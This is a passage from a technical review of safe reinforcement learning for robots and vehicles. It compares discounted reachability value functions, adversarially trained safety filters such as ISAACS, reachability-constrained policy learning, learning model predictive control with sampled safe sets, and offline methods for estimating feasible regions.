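For example, suppose a system stays at l = 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps later, where l = −1. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive if the failure is seven or more steps away, so at ten steps per second, a crash 0.7 seconds ahead would look avoidable. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive only if the failure is at least 69 steps away, but the learner then needs 69 updates instead of 7 to be sure of halving the largest error in its value estimates.

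*λ-Reachability* (2026) applies such equations to humanoid robots. It interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues, and notes that the discounted value approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1. Other recent papers look for a discount that leaves the safe set unchanged. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 discount as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a contraction that preserves the boundary V = 0, and reports close agreement with Hamilton–Jacobi solutions.

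*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts a state's value by the time a policy takes to reach a known safe region. If the policy gets there after k steps without a violation, the value is βᵏ for a discount factor β, and if it never does, the value is 0. Discounting never turns a positive value into 0, so for a fixed policy the set of successful states stays the same. A neural network could still have trouble telling a small positive value from 0. With β = 0.9, a state 50 steps from safety has a value of only about 0.005.

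All these equations need many samples to produce a safe set. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this makes safety hard to guarantee when a system learns during operation and has a limited number of attempts. In practice, engineers would have to train the safety value in a simulator first. The resulting set depends on the simulator, much as a computed tube depends on its model.

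### Training against a learned adversary

The equation from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues doesn't include a disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one, the opponent from the worst-case game. When controls and disturbances are continuous, a learner can't try every combination, so it has to learn the disturbance as well as the control.

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three neural networks together in simulation. The critic estimates the discounted safety value, the controller outputs the control that is safest by the critic's estimate, and the disturbance network outputs the most harmful disturbance within the designer's bounds. The algorithm updates the critic and the disturbance network more often than the controller, so the disturbance can adapt to the controller's latest policy.

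A controller trained against only one disturbance could learn to withstand it but remain weak against others. To prevent this, the algorithm keeps a leaderboard of controllers and disturbances from earlier stages of training. For each episode, it draws a disturbance from the leaderboard, favouring those that have caused the most failures.

The test system was a small simulated car on a straight road with obstacles. It had only five state variables, few enough for a grid solver, so Hsu and colleagues compared the networks with a nearly exact solution that used 91 million grid values. In a slice of the state space, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so its errors were mostly conservative despite the discount.

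Using the trained controller directly was less reliable. It failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states against the grid solver's worst disturbance. Simulated games against the learned disturbance also misclassified as safe 12% of the states where the controller failed in the true worst case. Such a prediction is too cautious if the controller is weak and overconfident if the disturbance is weak.

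Hsu and colleagues therefore trust neither network at run time. When a task controller proposes a control, their filter simulates that control followed by H steps of the learned safety policy. It then computes every position the car could reach along this route under disturbances within the bounds, assuming a simple tracking controller keeps steering the car back to the route. If none of these positions overlaps the failure set, the filter accepts the proposed control. Otherwise, it continues with the last fallback that passed the test.

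They tested the filters from 395 starting states, using the grid solver's worst disturbance.

| Filter | Runs without failure |
|---|---|
| Learned value must be at least 0 | 94% |
| Learned value must be at least 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulated game against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Simulated fallback against all disturbances, 50 steps | 100% |

The researchers chose starting states from which the learned policy could stay safe against this disturbance, so the results don't show how the filters perform from the rest of the safe set. The 0.05 threshold did as well as the full check and intervened about as often, but it required tuning, which is difficult without an exact solution to tune against.

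A theorem guarantees that, with the full check, a car that starts with a fallback that passes stays safe for at least H + 1 steps, however poor the learned networks are. A bad network can make the filter refuse good controls, but it can't make an unsafe fallback pass. Like any worst-case guarantee, the theorem requires correct inputs. It also requires a bound on the error from approximating the dynamics as linear. The experiments used a 5% larger disturbance bound in place of this error bound.

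The guarantee also lasts only as long as the horizon, which in the test is 5.1 seconds (51 steps of 0.1 seconds). Suppose a badly trained fallback lets the car coast at 20 m/s toward a wall 110 m away. The car covers 102 m in that time without hitting the wall, so it passes the check, but it is then 8 m from the wall and can't stop in time. Hsu and colleagues extend the guarantee indefinitely by also requiring the fallback to end in a set that a known policy never leaves, such as the set of parked states.

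A follow-up, *MAGICS* (2024), proves that a modified form of this adversarial training converges locally to an equilibrium between the players. The result makes training more dependable, but a locally optimal disturbance may still be weaker than the true worst case.

### Earning reward inside the feasible set

A driving policy that only maximises safety may never move the car. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises reward while limiting the expected total of some cost, with later costs counting for less. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a total averages danger over a whole trajectory, although a collision can happen at a single moment.

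Discounting makes this worse. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, the limit on total discounted cost is 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, with ten steps per second. A policy that crashes 23 seconds into every trip has a discounted cost of 0.099, so it meets the limit.

Yu and colleagues replace the total with the largest constraint violation that a state will lead to under the current policy. They call a state feasible if some policy can keep this largest violation at or below zero, so the largest feasible set is the safe set for a system without disturbances. The policy must maximise reward from feasible states without ever violating the constraint, while from all other states it only tries to minimise the largest violation.

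Their algorithm isn't given the feasible set in advance, so it learns a separate penalty weight for each state. While the current policy leads from a state to a violation, the weight for that state keeps rising. If the policy can learn to avoid the violation, the weight settles at a finite value, and training can improve the reward again. If no policy can avoid it, as for the car 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the weight rises to a preset maximum and the reward hardly affects training for that state.

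Yu and colleagues prove that this process converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the weights change much more slowly than the policy and the value estimates. Their practical version uses neural networks on continuous systems, where these conditions don't hold exactly, so its results are empirical.

For a system with two state variables, the learned feasible set closely matched the one computed numerically. The researchers then trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle that lay partly outside the permitted range of heights. Their policy ended with no violations and followed the circle closely where it could. A policy constrained by a hand-designed barrier function also had no violations, but the quadrotor only flew back and forth horizontally. Two methods that limited or penalised ordinary costs earned higher returns by breaking the height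 limits.

In navigation tasks with simulated laser sensors, Yu and colleagues' method had the fewest constraint violations of the methods compared, and its returns were similar to or better than those of the barrier-based methods. But all these figures describe trained policies. Although the method can find a safe set, it can't provide one for the first trial. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it violates constraints more often early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside.

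*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises further objections. The method assumes that the same control always has the same effect. In a random system, even the best policy may have some chance of failing from most states, so a strict feasible set would exclude most of the state space. The largest violation is also a weak training signal, because the value doesn't change if a policy learns to avoid a minor violation but still has a larger one later.

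### Storing the states that led to success

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, start with a successful run. The system repeats a task from the same starting state, such as laps of a race track, and ends each run at a state where it can remain at rest. The first run can be slow. For a race car, they suggest a simple controller that follows a path at very low speed.

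After each successful run, the method adds every state the system visited to the *sampled safe set*, along with the cost of finishing from that state. On the next run, the controller plans N steps ahead and may choose any route that satisfies the constraints and ends at a stored state. It minimises the cost of those N steps plus the stored cost of finishing, applies the first control and plans again.

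Suppose a car has to drive 12 m and stop, and can change its speed by at most 1 m/s in each one-second step. On the first run, it speeds up to 1 m/s and keeps that speed until it stops at the end, passing the 5 m mark after six seconds. With N = 4, the next run can begin with a faster plan in which the car speeds up to 2 m/s, holds that speed for a step and is back at 1 m/s at the 5 m mark after four seconds. That state is in the set from the first run, so the plan is allowed. If the car follows the plan and completes the run, the new states at 2 m/s are added to the set, and later plans can end there.

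The sampled safe set is control invariant because every stored state has a recorded control that leads to another stored state. Rosolia and Borrelli use this fact to prove that the controller always has a feasible plan. Suppose its current N-step plan ends at stored state s. One step later, it can drop the control it has just used and append the control recorded at s. The new plan also has N steps, satisfies the constraints and ends at a stored state. They use the same argument to prove that the objective being minimized never increases from one run to the next.

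The learner therefore improves without having to fail, and nobody has to compute a reachable tube. But the learner still needs a model, and the proof assumes that the model matches the real system exactly. The planning problem is also hard to solve exactly, because the controller has to choose one of many separate points as its end state.

### Where noise breaks the argument

If a gust moves the car to 5.1 m instead of 5 m, the car is no longer at a stored state, so it has no recorded control. The old control would probably still work, but the proof no longer applies. With continuous states and random disturbances, a car will almost never return to exactly the same point.

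Luck is a more serious problem, as it was with accident-free driving records. One success proves that a state is safe in a deterministic system, because the same controls will always work again, but in a noisy system it shows only that failure from that state isn't certain. If a learner tries ten shortcuts once each and each has an 80% chance of success, it will store about eight of them as safe, and each of those will fail one time in five on later runs.

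*Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) repairs the argument for linear systems. The method stores every state that the disturbance could have led to under the same controller, not only the states the system visited, and then adds all the states in between. In a linear system, if a car is halfway between two stored states, a control halfway between the two recorded there takes it halfway between the two states that followed. The filled-in set is therefore invariant against every disturbance within the bounds.

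*Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) similarly computes a robust invariant set and, with each iteration, enlarges the region from which its controller works. Both methods restore the guarantee by adding a worst-case calculation to the recorded runs. Filling in the gaps between runs would also fail if some runs passed an obstacle on one side and some on the other, as with the mixtures of Lindner and colleagues.

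### Replacing stored points with estimates

Robots that handle rope or work from camera images have no linear model, and two images are never identical. A learner can instead estimate how densely its successful runs cover each region, and treat a state as safe if the density is above a threshold. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (2019) uses this idea to keep exploration near earlier successes. It needs a modest number of demonstrations, which may be far from optimal, and a signal that marks task completion.

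In a knot-tying task on a da Vinci surgical robot, SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 training iterations, while the comparison methods succeeded in less than 5%. It learned the policy directly on the robot in under an hour. The paper also reports that SAVED satisfied constraints better than three other reinforcement learning algorithms across tests that included six simulated tasks.

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends safe sets to images. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a classifier labels the result as inside or outside the safe set. The planner must then keep the robot able to return to that set. Wilcox and colleagues tested the method in four settings, including a simulated task of pushing several objects in turn and a cable-routing task on a physical robot.

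A density estimate or a classifier tolerates small differences between runs, but the resulting set is no longer provably invariant. It can include states that no run visited, for which there is no recorded control. Suppose a robot's successful runs pass 0.3 m from the edge of a table, and the estimate spreads each recorded point over a radius of 0.5 m. States up to 0.2 m beyond the edge could then count as safe. A smaller radius would prevent this but also exclude more of the table. The right radius depends on where the edge is, which the successful runs don't show.

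### Estimating the feasible region from a log

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying new actions. Unlike a set of successful demonstrations, the log may contain failures. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) introduces FISOR, which estimates the largest feasible region from the log before training a policy. Inside this region, the policy maximises reward using only controls that should keep the system there. Outside it, the policy reduces violations as far as it can. Because FISOR estimates the region first, its policy does not train against a changing set, as it would in the method of Yu and colleagues, where the set and the policy change together.

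The maximum over controls in the safety equation is dangerous for an offline learner because it favors controls whose values the network overestimates. The network assigns a value to every control, including those that nobody used in a given state. Suppose ten untried controls all have a true value of −1, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +0.54, so the unsafe state will usually look safe. The update then passes this error on to states that lead there. An offline learner can't discover the mistake by trying the control, as a learner on a real car would.

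One remedy is to take the maximum only over controls that appear in the log for similar states. The estimated region then contains only states that the logged controls can keep safe, so if the log shows only gentle braking, the region will be too small. Luck can still affect the estimate, because in a noisy system the best recorded outcome may not be repeatable.

A log may also contain too few failures to locate the failure set. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a learned model to generate the missing cost signals. It defines the largest feasible set as Yu and colleagues do, through the worst constraint value along a trajectory. Any error in the generated costs would carry over into the estimated set.

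### How the two routes compare

The results for ISAACS, reachability-constrained learning and SAVED date from 2019 to 2022 and measure different things. Hsu and colleagues counted safe runs against a worst-case disturbance, Yu and colleagues tracked violations and returns during training, and the robot results for SAVED are task completion rates, so SAVED's 75% success rate at tying knots can't be compared with ISAACS's 100% safe rate for a simulated car.

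The baselines don't compare how often a learner fails with computed and demonstrated sets either. Hsu and colleagues compared ISAACS with an exact grid solution and with controllers trained under random disturbances or none. Yu and colleagues used cost limits, penalties and hand-designed safety functions as baselines, but no set learned from demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues came closest by comparing the shapes of a learned constraint and a computed tube, but they didn't test how often a learner would fail with either.

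None of these experiments therefore shows which kind of set lets a learner earn more reward for the same number of failures. A direct test using the car and the wall could give one learner the computed boundary for a wet road (50 m at 20 m/s) and another the states from a single slow approach. It would measure travel times and count crashes from the first trial onwards, and it would include repeat runs on roads with less grip than the engineer assumed or the recorded driver encountered.
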